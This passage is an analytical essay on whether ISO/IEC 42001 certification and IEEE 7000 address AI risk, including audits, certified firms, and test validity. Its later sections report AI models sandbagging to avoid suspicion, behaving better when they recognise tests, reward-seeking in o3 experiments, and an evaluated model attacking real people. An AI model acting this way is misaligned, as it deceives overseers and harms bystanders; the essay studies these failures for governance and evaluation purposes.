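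The developer's risk criteria divide harms into minor, moderate and serious. A wrong refusal counts as moderate, because the sum is usually under €200 and staff can reverse the decision. For moderate harms, management accepts up to 10 cases per 1,000 claims. The agent wrongly refuses 6 per 1,000, so the risk is acceptable. The developer keeps an existing control, a link in every refusal that lets the customer ask a person to review the decision. A manager signs the entry.

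The standard would also have allowed a limit of 1 per 1,000. The same test result would then be unacceptable, and the developer would have to treat the risk. The developer could require staff to check every refusal before the agent sends it, and list this check in the Statement of Applicability as an additional control. In a trial of this check, staff catch 11 of the 12 errors.

| Field | Limit of 10 per 1,000 | Limit of 1 per 1,000 |
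|---|---|---|
| Risk | The agent refuses a refund the customer is owed | The same |
| Likelihood | 6 per 1,000 claims | The same |
| Severity | Moderate | The same |
| Decision | Accept | Treat |
| Control | A link for requesting a second look | The link, and a staff check of every refusal |
| Remaining likelihood | 6 per 1,000 | 0.5 per 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals in a month with 20,000 claims | About 120 | About 10 |
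| Extra staff time per month | None | 75 hours, at three minutes per refusal |

The agent, the test and the severity rating are the same in both columns. Under the lenient limit, the agent wrongly refuses about 110 more customers a month, but the developer conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 under either limit.

A reasonable argument for the lenient limit is that the agent improves on the process it replaced, a comparison that ISO/IEC 23894 suggests. When the two support workers re-examined the 2,000 old claims, they found that the shop's staff had wrongly refused 16.

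The limit also suits the people who set it. If the average claim is €40 and nobody uses the link, customers lose about €4,800 a month and the shop keeps the money. The developer loses nothing and saves its client 75 hours of work. The customers had no say in the limit and will probably never hear of it.

The policy commits the developer to meet applicable requirements, so the developer could not decide to refuse refunds that the law guarantees. But this commitment doesn't settle how many honest mistakes are tolerable.

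The developer also decides how much evidence is enough. One remaining error in 2,000 claims is compatible with a true rate of almost 3 per 1,000, so the trial does not show that the agent meets the strict limit. Twelve errors are compatible with a true rate of about 10.5 per 1,000, just over the lenient limit. A cautious developer would compare these upper estimates with the limits, and the agent would fail in both columns. Most companies would probably use the best estimate instead, and clause 6.1.2 allows either approach.

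### Why the standard leaves so much open

The main argument for this design is that the same twelve pages have to work for a hospital that buys software to read scans, a bank that builds its own credit model and an eight-person company that sells an AI agent that handles refunds. An error rate that is tolerable in film recommendations could be disastrous in diagnosis. The people closest to a system usually know best what can go wrong with it, and the standard requires them to write that down.

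Open wording also keeps the standard usable as AI systems change. ISO/IEC published it in December 2023, when few companies let a language model make payments. If the committee had written fixed tests for that year's chatbots, many of those tests would now be useless. The planning clauses do not depend on any particular kind of model, so the refund agent's developer can apply them unchanged.

The shared structure also saves work. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) argues that a company with an information security management system can add one for AI "with minimal effort". TVS SCS UK did this by first mapping the new requirements to its existing security system. The refund agent's developer, which has no such system, would save much less.

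One objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that each organisation sets the criteria by which others will judge it. *CORTEX* (2025) criticises the standard for defining no taxonomy of AI failures and no way to score the risk of a particular system. One company might list 60 risks for an agent and another six, and an auditor would have no common list to compare them with. Annex C and the companion guidance suggest sources of risk, but organisations don't have to use them.

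Surve and colleagues tried to measure how much conformity to the standard differs from good practice. They invented a company that runs a fleet of autonomous vehicles, wrote an audit record for it, and scored each practice on five dimensions, including monitoring and traceability. In this record, 89.9% of the entries conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of those qualified as what they called "High-assurance". Under other definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.

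The researchers made up both the fleet and the scale, so these percentages are not evidence about real companies. The example still shows that the two judgments can differ. An auditor can correctly find that a monitoring process exists and meets the clause, while an engineer who examines the same process finds it too weak for a vehicle that could kill someone.

Their real case is the Cruise robotaxi accident of October 2023. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath, and remote staff could not intervene before it finished. The accident happened two months before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, so it is not evidence that the standard failed. But a developer could follow every step from clause 4 to clause 10 and still not consider that a person might be under the car,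 unless someone raised it in the risk assessment.

On balance, letting each organisation set its own criteria is reasonable for a standard that covers all uses of AI, and a single set of limits would probably have been worse. However, anyone comparing two companies that conform to the standard needs to see their risk criteria and test criteria. An organisation must make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", but the clause on risk criteria has no similar requirement.

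A customer with enough bargaining power can close part of this gap by contract. The shop could require the refund agent to make at most one wrong refusal per 1,000 claims, specify the test and how much evidence is needed, and demand the results before each release. Under clause 4, the developer can take contractual obligations into account, and its policy commits it to meeting applicable requirements. The developer could then no longer choose the lenient limit. The shop's customers, who bear the loss, have no contract with the developer and would have to rely on the shop to ask for these terms.

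## What a certification audit checks and what certified developers have shown

A shop that can't judge a developer's risk criteria itself may ask for a certificate instead. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 means an outside body examined the developer's AI management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. How much the shop learns from the certificate depends mainly on that scope and on what the auditors looked at.

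### Accreditation and the rules for certifiers

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates, as an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) explains. The company seeking a certificate chooses and pays its certifier. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. The ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman, which certified Anthropic, and the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026.

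Company announcements can confuse these roles. Microsoft describes one of its certifiers, Mastermind, as "an ISO-accredited certification body", but ISO doesn't accredit anyone. It publishes the standards that accreditation bodies use to judge certifiers.

The main standard for certifiers is ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certification of every kind of management system. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for certifiers of AI management systems. In *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, BSI (2025) justified specific competence criteria on the grounds that this certification market is new. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic obtained their first ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

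The final draft from ISO (2025) is strict about conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security or data protection, or on risk management. It may not carry out a client's internal audits either, even under another name such as "inspection". It may teach public courses and point out where a client could improve, as long as it doesn't recommend a specific solution. These rules stop a certifier from auditing its own work, but they don't remove the more basic conflict that a certifier known for tough audits may lose clients to a more lenient one.

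Auditors also need to know about AI. The certifier must define what its people need to know, including the client's "technical area", such as natural language processing or fraud detection. The knowledge can be spread across a team. For the refund agent, a suitable team would understand both language models and retail payments. An auditor who had only certified image recognition would need help from a colleague.

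The time an audit takes depends on how many people under the organisation's control work on the AI life cycle, with adjustments for other factors. Headcount is easy to verify but only a rough guide to risk. Eight people can run an agent that makes thousands of payments a week, and a company that hands much of its development to AI agents has fewer people to count.

### From the first audit to recertification

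Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the first certification audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the main documents, such as the scope statement and the Statement of Applicability, and decide whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether the organisation does what the documents describe, and whether its management system works well enough to achieve its intended results.

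A failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. A developer that never carried out a risk assessment would have a major nonconformity, while one missing training record would probably be minor. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the organisation has corrected any major nonconformities, but it can accept a plan for correcting minor ones. The person or committee that decides whether to grant the certificate must not have carried out the audit.

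A certificate lasts three years. The certifier makes a surveillance visit at least once a calendar year, and the first must take place within twelve months of the certification decision. These visits are shorter than the first audit and cover only part of the system, including internal audits, complaints, changes, and progress on earlier nonconformities. Before the certificate expires, the certifier reviews the whole system again in a recertification audit. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or reduce its scope.

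The yearly audit schedule comes from factories and offices, where a process may stay the same for years. An AI developer can replace its model several times between audits. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the developer to repeat its assessments after a significant change, but the auditors may not find out for months whether it did.

### What auditors look at, and whether they test models

Auditors gather evidence by reading records, interviewing people and watching them work. To check the control on verification and validation, for example, an auditor might ask for the test criteria, pick three releases, and look for each release's test results and any action taken after a failed test. Interviews help expose a process that exists only on paper. If the procedure allows support staff to reverse the agent's decisions, an auditor can ask one of them to show how.

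An engineer may run a test while the auditor watches, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require the auditor to test the model independently. ISO treats product certification as a separate activity, which falls under ISO/IEC 17065 and can lead to a mark on the product itself. A product certification scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the certificate doesn't replace product certification.

This division of labour makes some sense. Auditors who spend a few days at a company are unlikely to test its language model better than the engineers who work on it all year, and their time may be better spent finding out whether the engineers' test results can stop a release. But if the developer's tests miss a failure, the auditors will usually miss it too.

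Auditors also rely on samples. Suppose the refund agent's developer hires an accredited certifier because larger shops have begun to ask for a certificate. In stage 1, the auditor points out that "our AI services" is too vague for a scope statement. The developer narrows the scope to the refund agent, in its roles as the agent's producer and provider. The new scope leaves out the coding agents the developer's engineers use, one of which can change the refund agent's software.

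In stage 2, the auditor checks the link that lets refused customers ask for a review. Customers made 400 such requests in the last quarter, and the auditor picks 20. One has no recorded answer, so the auditor raises a minor nonconformity. The developer finds 19 more requests with no recorded answer among the other 380 and introduces a weekly check. The auditor found the problem partly by luck, because a random sample of 20 would have missed all 20 such requests about 35% of the time.

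The auditor also confirms that a manager approved the limit of 10 wrong refusals per 1,000 claims and that the developer tested the agent against it. Since the standard lets the developer choose the limit, a lenient one is not a nonconformity. The developer gets its certificate without the auditor sending the agent any messages.

### What certified companies have published

ServiceNow, which makes software for managing work inside companies, published an unusually complete certification scope in a footnote to its announcement. The certification "is limited to the Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) supporting ServiceNow AI", including agents and tools that use ServiceNow's own models or those of other companies. The footnote also lists ServiceNow's roles as AI producer and AI provider, and identifies the Statement of Applicability as version 1.0, dated 22 August 2025.

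The product names on ServiceNow's certificate show a buyer whether it covers what they are paying for. The roles suggest that it doesn't cover AI that ServiceNow only uses in its own offices. The version and date let the buyer ask for the right document. The certificate includes tools built on other companies' models, but that doesn't mean an auditor examined how those companies trained the models.

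In the main text of the announcement, ServiceNow wrote that the certification validates that its "AI capabilities meet rigorous standards and requirements". The footnote is more accurate, because the certificate covers a management system and not the capabilities of any model.

AWS announced its certification in November 2024 for four services: Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use models from several companies, the workplace assistant Amazon Q Business, and two services that extract text from documents and speech. A year later it passed its first surveillance audit "with no findings", according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*, meaning that the auditors found nothing to report in what they examined. This is not a test result for the models on Bedrock, and a certification of Amazon's services can hardly cover how another company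 trained a model that Amazon resells.

Microsoft has one certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and another for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says the first audit covered how Microsoft manages risks in developing, deploying and operating the two products. Microsoft makes the report from the first audit available along with the certificate, and the report is more useful to a careful buyer than any announcement. Microsoft also tells customers who want their own certification that they must have their own use of Copilot assessed.

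Anthropic's certificate is the most interesting for AI safety because the company trains frontier models. In its announcement of 13 January 2025, Anthropic (2025) called the certification "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. It listed policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems, along with "rigorous testing and monitoring". The announcement names no products or models and refers readers to the certificate on the company's Trust Center. The public registry entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), doesn't state the certificate's scope either.

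IBM announced its certification as a developer of the open Granite models, so model development is central to what it presents as certified. Less information is public about Google's certification. CEPA reports that Google Cloud has certification for parts of its AI operations but doesn't list them.

Sources conflict on whether OpenAI is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. CEPA includes it among the certified companies, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists only two other ISO/IEC standards, on information security and privacy. The welcome text of OpenAI's *Trust Portal* also names only security and privacy standards. A certificate might exist without appearing on either page, so a customer who needs one should ask OpenAI for it.

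| Company | Scope in its public statements | Training of models | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Four named services | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Named Copilot products; Azure AI Foundry Models | Product development included; training of the underlying models not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic | "Our AI management system" | Development mentioned, but no models named | Not stated |
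| IBM | Development of the Granite models | Appears to be included | Not stated |
| ServiceNow | ServiceNow AI, as producer and provider | Use of its own models included; their training not stated | Not stated |

The last column matters because a developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. If a certificate covers only products, the audit behind it did not check how the company manages this internal use.

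Published case studies provide little evidence of results. TVS SCS UK's account of applying the standard to its staff assistant can help another company plan its work, but it covers one organisation and has no comparison group, so it can't show whether certification makes an AI system safer. The video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards had given it structure for managing risk, security and privacy. That benefit is believable, but it concerns the company's processes rather than its product's behaviour.

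### A certificate beside a review of model risk

Anthropic has also published detailed arguments about the risk from its models, so a certificate can be compared with a different kind of outside check. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a long section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The section rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had.

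The report covers unreleased models and considers harm from Anthropic's internal use of them, which it treats as a greater concern than use by customers. It also lists weaknesses in its own argument. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

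The certificate and this verdict can both be accurate. An auditor checks whether Anthropic's process for assessing risks meets the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, while METR asked whether the evidence supports a particular conclusion about particular models. A company can satisfy an auditor by assigning responsibility for the assessment, following its method, stating the limits of the result and having management approve it, and still not have enough evidence to rule out the danger. The standard doesn't require that much evidence and lets management accept the remaining risk.

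The certificate is also older than the risk report. Schellman issued it by January 2025, while the report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. Later surveillance audits would have checked whether the management system kept up, but they would not have determined whether a new model was safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues described METR's review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions. An auditor who interviews staff and traces records could discover a lapsed monitoring procedure that reviewers reading only the company's report might miss. METR's reviewers were better placed than such an auditor to notice that a procedure wouldn't catch a deceptive model even if staff followed it exactly.

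Elsewhere, METR has drawn the same distinction between a conclusion and the support for it. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, METR had extensive access to non-public data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has no comparable duty to publish a disagreement with a client. The auditor's report goes to the client, and the public usually sees only the certificate.

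### What older management standards changed

ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO 14001, on environmental management, have been in use for decades. Both are process standards, and certifiers audit organizations against them under ISO/IEC 17021-1, so research on them is the closest available guide to what certification might do for AI.

*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Facilities with ISO 14001 certification reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after the study accounted for past emissions and legal compliance, and tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. This is fairly good evidence that a process standard can change more than paperwork, although a statistical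 correction can't fully replace random assignment.

The results for ISO 9001 are more mixed. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters with similar non-adopters among nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and among the surviving companies, adopters' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. The benefits were clearest in business results, which companies seek certification to improve, and weakest in worker safety. Matching also can't rule out that better-managed companies chose to adopt the standard.

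An experiment on pollution audits shows how much an auditor's incentives matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

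Accredited certifiers of AI management systems work under stricter rules than the auditors in Gujarat did, so we can't assume that they misreport on the same scale. But their clients also choose and pay them, and ISO/IEC 42006 does not change that arrangement. Their findings would also be harder to check than a chimney's emissions, which an inspector can measure again, because auditors of AI management systems often have no agreed measurement to repeat.

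The effects of ISO 14001 were also easier to study than those of ISO/IEC 42001 because American factories already had to report their emissions to the government, which let researchers compare certified and uncertified facilities. AI developers report nothing comparable about how often their systems deceive people or pursue the wrong goal. Until they do, researchers studying even a large number of certified developers would have little to measure except complaints and publicly known incidents.

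### Questions to ask about a certificate

A buyer can answer the first few of these questions from the certificate and a public directory. The rest require documents or answers from the developer, which a regulator may have the power to demand.

- Which body accredited the certifier, and does the accreditation cover ISO/IEC 42001? Accreditation for information security alone is not enough.
- Does the scope name the product on sale? For an agent built on a licensed model, the buyer may need to ask about two certificates, one for the agent's developer and one for the laboratory.
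- Does the scope include training, and models that the developer uses only internally? A regulator concerned with frontier AI should probably ask this first.
- Which controls does the current Statement of Applicability exclude, and why?
- What result would the developer have considered unacceptable? If nobody can give a number or a clear description, the risk criteria are probably too vague to stop a release.
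- How many days did the auditors spend, which records did they sample, and what nonconformities did they raise? A clean report after a short visit is weaker evidence than a report with three minor nonconformities that the developer then corrected.
- Has the developer changed the model, its tools or its permissions since the last audit? If so, the buyer should ask for the assessment that followed the change.
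- Who outside the company has tested the model itself, what could they see, and could the company have stopped them from publishing a bad result?

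## Whether the requirements reach deception and misgeneralization

ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention deception by an AI system or misgeneralization, and neither does Spiekermann and Winkler's account of the steps of IEEE 7000. Both standards contain general duties that a competent developer could hardly meet in late 2026 without checking for these failures, but a developer can probably still pass an audit without doing so. Checking for them relies mostly on tests, which give weaker evidence about these two failures than about ordinary faults.

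### The clauses, graded

In the table, "general duty" means "covered by a general duty". Some grades hold only under a condition, which the table states. The grades for IEEE 7000 are based on the published descriptions of its steps.

| Clause or step | What the developer must do | Deception | Misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000, clause 7 | Describe how the system should work, and where | Not required | Not required |
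| IEEE 7000, clause 8 | Find and rank what stakeholders value | General duty, through honesty | Not required |
| IEEE 7000, ethical value requirements | Turn value qualities into requirements | General duty, if honesty is a core value | Not required |
| IEEE 7000, risk-based design | Find what could leave a requirement unmet | General duty, if honesty is a core value | General duty |
| IEEE 7000, validation | Check that the values appear in use | General duty, if honesty is a core value | General duty |
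| IEEE 7000, transparency management | Record decisions and share information about them | Not required | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clauses 4–5 | Set the scope, policy and responsibilities | Not required | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 6.1.2 | Assess risks to the AI objectives | General duty, if it threatens an objective | General duty, if it threatens an objective |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 6.1.3 | Treat risks and compare controls with Annex A | Not required | Not required |
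| ISO/IEC 42001, 6.1.4 | Assess consequences for people and society | General duty | General duty |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 8.1 | Control planned changes and review the effects of unintended ones | General duty | General duty |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 9.1 | Choose monitoring methods that give valid results | General duty | General duty |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 9.2–10 | Audit, review and correct the management system | Not required | Not required |
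| Control A.6.2.4 | Define tests and the criteria for using them | General duty, unless excluded | General duty, unless excluded |
| Control A.6.2.6 | Define monitoring, repairs and updates | Not required | General duty, unless excluded |
| Control A.6.2.8 | Keep event logs while the system is in use | Not required | Not required |
| Annex C | Nothing; it is informative | Not required | Not required |

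The annexes of ISO/IEC 42001 come closest to mentioning either failure. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the standard without changes. The guidance in Annex B mentions misinformation, but it refers to people using AI to mislead others, for instance with deepfakes. Annex B also suggests telling users that they are dealing with an AI system, but the refund agent could do that and still lie about the warehouse.

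Annex C lists seven sources of risk: complex environments, lack of transparency, the level of automation, the data used for machine learning, hardware, problems in the life cycle, and technology that is too new or too familiar. It doesn't list a system learning an unintended goal. The same annex includes robustness as an objective, which concerns whether a system has "comparable performance" on new data and on its training data. A system that misgeneralizes can still do well on this, depending on what the developer measures. If the measure is fluency, for example, an agent that pays angry fraudsters does well because it handles their messages as fluently as the honest complaints it was trained on.

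The event-log control gets a low grade for addressing deception because it requires a log to exist but doesn't require anyone to compare it with what the agent claims to have done.

### What a careful reading of the duties covers

When a system talks to people, someone in a workshop will usually bring up honesty, even if they know nothing about AI. Truthfulness was also among the core values identified in the study of the careers chatbot. Once honesty is in the Value Register, IEEE 7000 requires the team to ask what could prevent the system from meeting the honesty requirements.

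By late 2026, a team's list of threats to honesty should include the model itself, because there are public examples of models misleading the people who check their work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recount a case that Anthropic documented in one of its Claude Mythos models. The model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A team that has read about such cases and still leaves the model off its list isn't doing the step competently.

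A similar argument applies to ISO/IEC 42001, whose impact assessment covers a customer who loses money because of an invented warehouse check, even if no company objective mentions honesty. The standard's introduction states that machine learning changes how systems are "developed, justified and deployed", and that a lack of transparency can call for different safeguards.

The wording of clause 9.1 best supports this argument. It requires the organisation to determine, as applicable, methods of monitoring and evaluation "to ensure valid results". If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test result isn't a valid measure of its behaviour in use. A developer who knows about the problem and ignores it would struggle to defend the method. The guidance in Annex B also supports the argument. It recommends test data that represent the intended domain, test conditions as close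 as possible to real use, and monitoring for changes in the data a system receives after release. It also mentions deliberately introducing faulty data to see how performance changes.

There's also a reasonable argument against naming the failures at all, since a definition of AI deception written in 2023 might well have left out an agent that falsifies a case log. Some developers already look for these failures without a clause that names them. For example, in its August 2026 risk report, written under its own safety policy, Anthropic makes separate arguments about unknown misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and misalignment that appears only in some contexts.

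### A developer who conforms without looking

Suppose a different company builds a refund agent and sets AI objectives of answering within a minute and keeping customer satisfaction above 85%. Its risk assessment lists data leaks, downtime and wrong refusals. Its impact assessment covers customers who are short of money. The company tests the agent on 3,000 conversations and scores the replies for accuracy and tone. After launch, it tracks response times, satisfaction and the total refunded.

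An agent that falsely claims to have checked the warehouse might do well on all of these measures, and an agent that refunds people because they are angry might do even better on satisfaction. The company still has the records that the clauses require, and an auditor who wanted to object would have to point to a "shall" sentence that the company had not met. The most likely one is the requirement for "valid results", but the company can answer that its measures of response time and satisfaction are valid.

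The annexes don't close this gap. All the useful advice about representative test data is in Annex B, and under the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, organisations don't have to justify leaving that guidance out.

IEEE 7000 is a little harder to satisfy in this way, because the company would have to consult stakeholders. But honesty is in the original refund agent's register only because one support worker raised it. Otherwise, the team would have had no honesty requirement to examine for threats.

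If the standards did require a search for deception, it is fairly clear what a developer would have to show. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend), proposes four claims in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) that a developer should be able to make about a model that might subvert its developer: training didn't reward subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it while in use inside the company, and people would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred. A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without being able to make any of these claims. This is less surprising given that the standard mainly addresses narrow AI systems, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

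The general duties are probably enough to get a conscientious team to check for deception, because people ordinarily care about honesty and know how to complain when it is missing. They won't compel a careless team to do so, and an auditor would have difficulty insisting on it.

Misgeneralization is harder to catch, even for a conscientious team, because workshop participants are unlikely to raise the concern that the model has learned a rule that only resembles the right one. The refund agent's developer tests pairs of polite and furious messages only because a warehouse worker guessed that customers would learn to shout. If the agent had instead learned to favour customers who mention a lawyer or write long messages, both messages in each of the 1,000 pairs could have received the same decision, and the developer would have had no reason to worry.

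### What 3,000 clean tests show

Both standards let a developer infer how a system will behave in use from how it behaved in tests. This works well for many products, but a few calculations show when it fails.

Suppose the refund agent's developer runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no false reports. If the agent's true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 3,000 clean tests would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. The conclusion holds only if real conversations resemble the tests.

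Now suppose that 5% of real conversations are unlike anything in the tests, and the agent fails in 10% of those. Even if it fails in only 0.1% of the others, the overall rate is:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

With 20,000 claims a month, that means about 120 failures, when the developer would have expected no more than 20 from the tests. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind could lower the limit for familiar conversations to 0.01%, but the overall rate would still be about 0.5%. The developer would learn far more from 300 tests on unfamiliar conversations, which would produce about 30 failures. Misgeneralization is roughly like this, and it is difficult to test for because nobody knows in advance which conversations are unfamiliar.

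Developers can also underestimate the failure rate if the agent recognises tests. Suppose it makes a false report in 1% of real conversations but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 96% of tests. Only 120 of the 3,000 tests then show its normal behaviour, so the developer would expect about 1 failure, compared with about 30 if the agent couldn't recognise tests. The developer would have a 30% chance of seeing no failures and announcing a limit of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate.

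Here too, more testing of the same kind would make the developer much surer of a wrong estimate. In 30,000 tests the agent would fail about 12 times, and the estimated failure rate would still be 25 times too low.

Neither standard sets a minimum number of tests, and the calculations suggest that such a minimum wouldn't solve the problem. It would be more useful to require developers to explain why they think their tests resemble real use and how they have checked whether the system can tell the two apart.

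### Whether models behave differently in tests

The 96% in the last calculation was an assumption. So was the extreme case that recognising a test removes every failure. A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would have otherwise.

There is little evidence on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness of being tested, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. A score of 6 means that evidence from inside the model linked this awareness to a concrete choice. However, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, including whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

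In a small experiment described in the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. When peralice added a line to the prompt identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made hardly any difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

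The experiment took a couple of days, used one task, and relied on telling the model about the test instead of letting it notice, and peralice called the findings "very tentative". Still, the size of the drop allows a more realistic calculation. If the refund agent's failures fell to about a fifth of their normal rate whenever it recognised a test, the developer would see about 7 failures in 3,000 tests. That is much better than 1, but it would still underestimate the true rate by a factor of four.

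A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave badly. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Such an attack tampers with something that other people's systems depend on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

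Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model evidently thought nothing was real. This seems right, given that Mythos 5 was wrong about its targets being simulated.

The refund agent's developer can address test recognition with fairly little effort. Its first tests used customers called "Test Customer 17" and order numbers that ran from 1 to 3,000. For the next release, the developer replays old messages with realistic names, order histories and spelling mistakes, and compares the failure rates of the two sets. A large gap would suggest that the easier set had made the agent look better than it was. If there's no gap, the agent may have behaved consistently or recognised both sets as tests.

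### Training that teaches the wrong goal

Misgeneralization first became well known through simple games. In 2022 experiments by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, which Højmark and colleagues use to introduce the problem, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right through the level instead. Running right had led to the coin during training, so both goals produced the same behaviour and earned the same reward. Similarly, a pneumonia detector from 2018 had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of the disease.

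These systems were simple enough that researchers could move the coin and watch what happened. A language model may learn a goal that is harder to test for. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that can work out what the grader rewards may start to aim for that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one with the intended goal, so both pass ordinary validation.

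Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Then they:

1. made two copies of each version
2. trained one copy on invented documents which stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy on documents that stated the reverse
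3. gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor
4. compared how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

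The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that honesty earned a reward, but broke it nearly 90% of the time when given the opposite belief. A developer who saw only the first result would probably call it honest.

The experiment shows that a model can pass an honesty test for a reason that won't hold once it believes something else is being scored, and a test that only records the model's answers can't reveal this. It doesn't show that released models behave this way, because they go through safety training and nobody plants false beliefs in them. Each percentage comes from roughly 300 attempts. The trend towards the grader appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations but varied between tasks, while the model's sensitivity to other people's preferences changed little.

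More varied training is the usual remedy for a wrong goal, because it includes situations where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behaviour. In the coin game, the researchers can put the coin in different places. Højmark and colleagues argue that varied training may fail to correct reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences scores well in every new situation.

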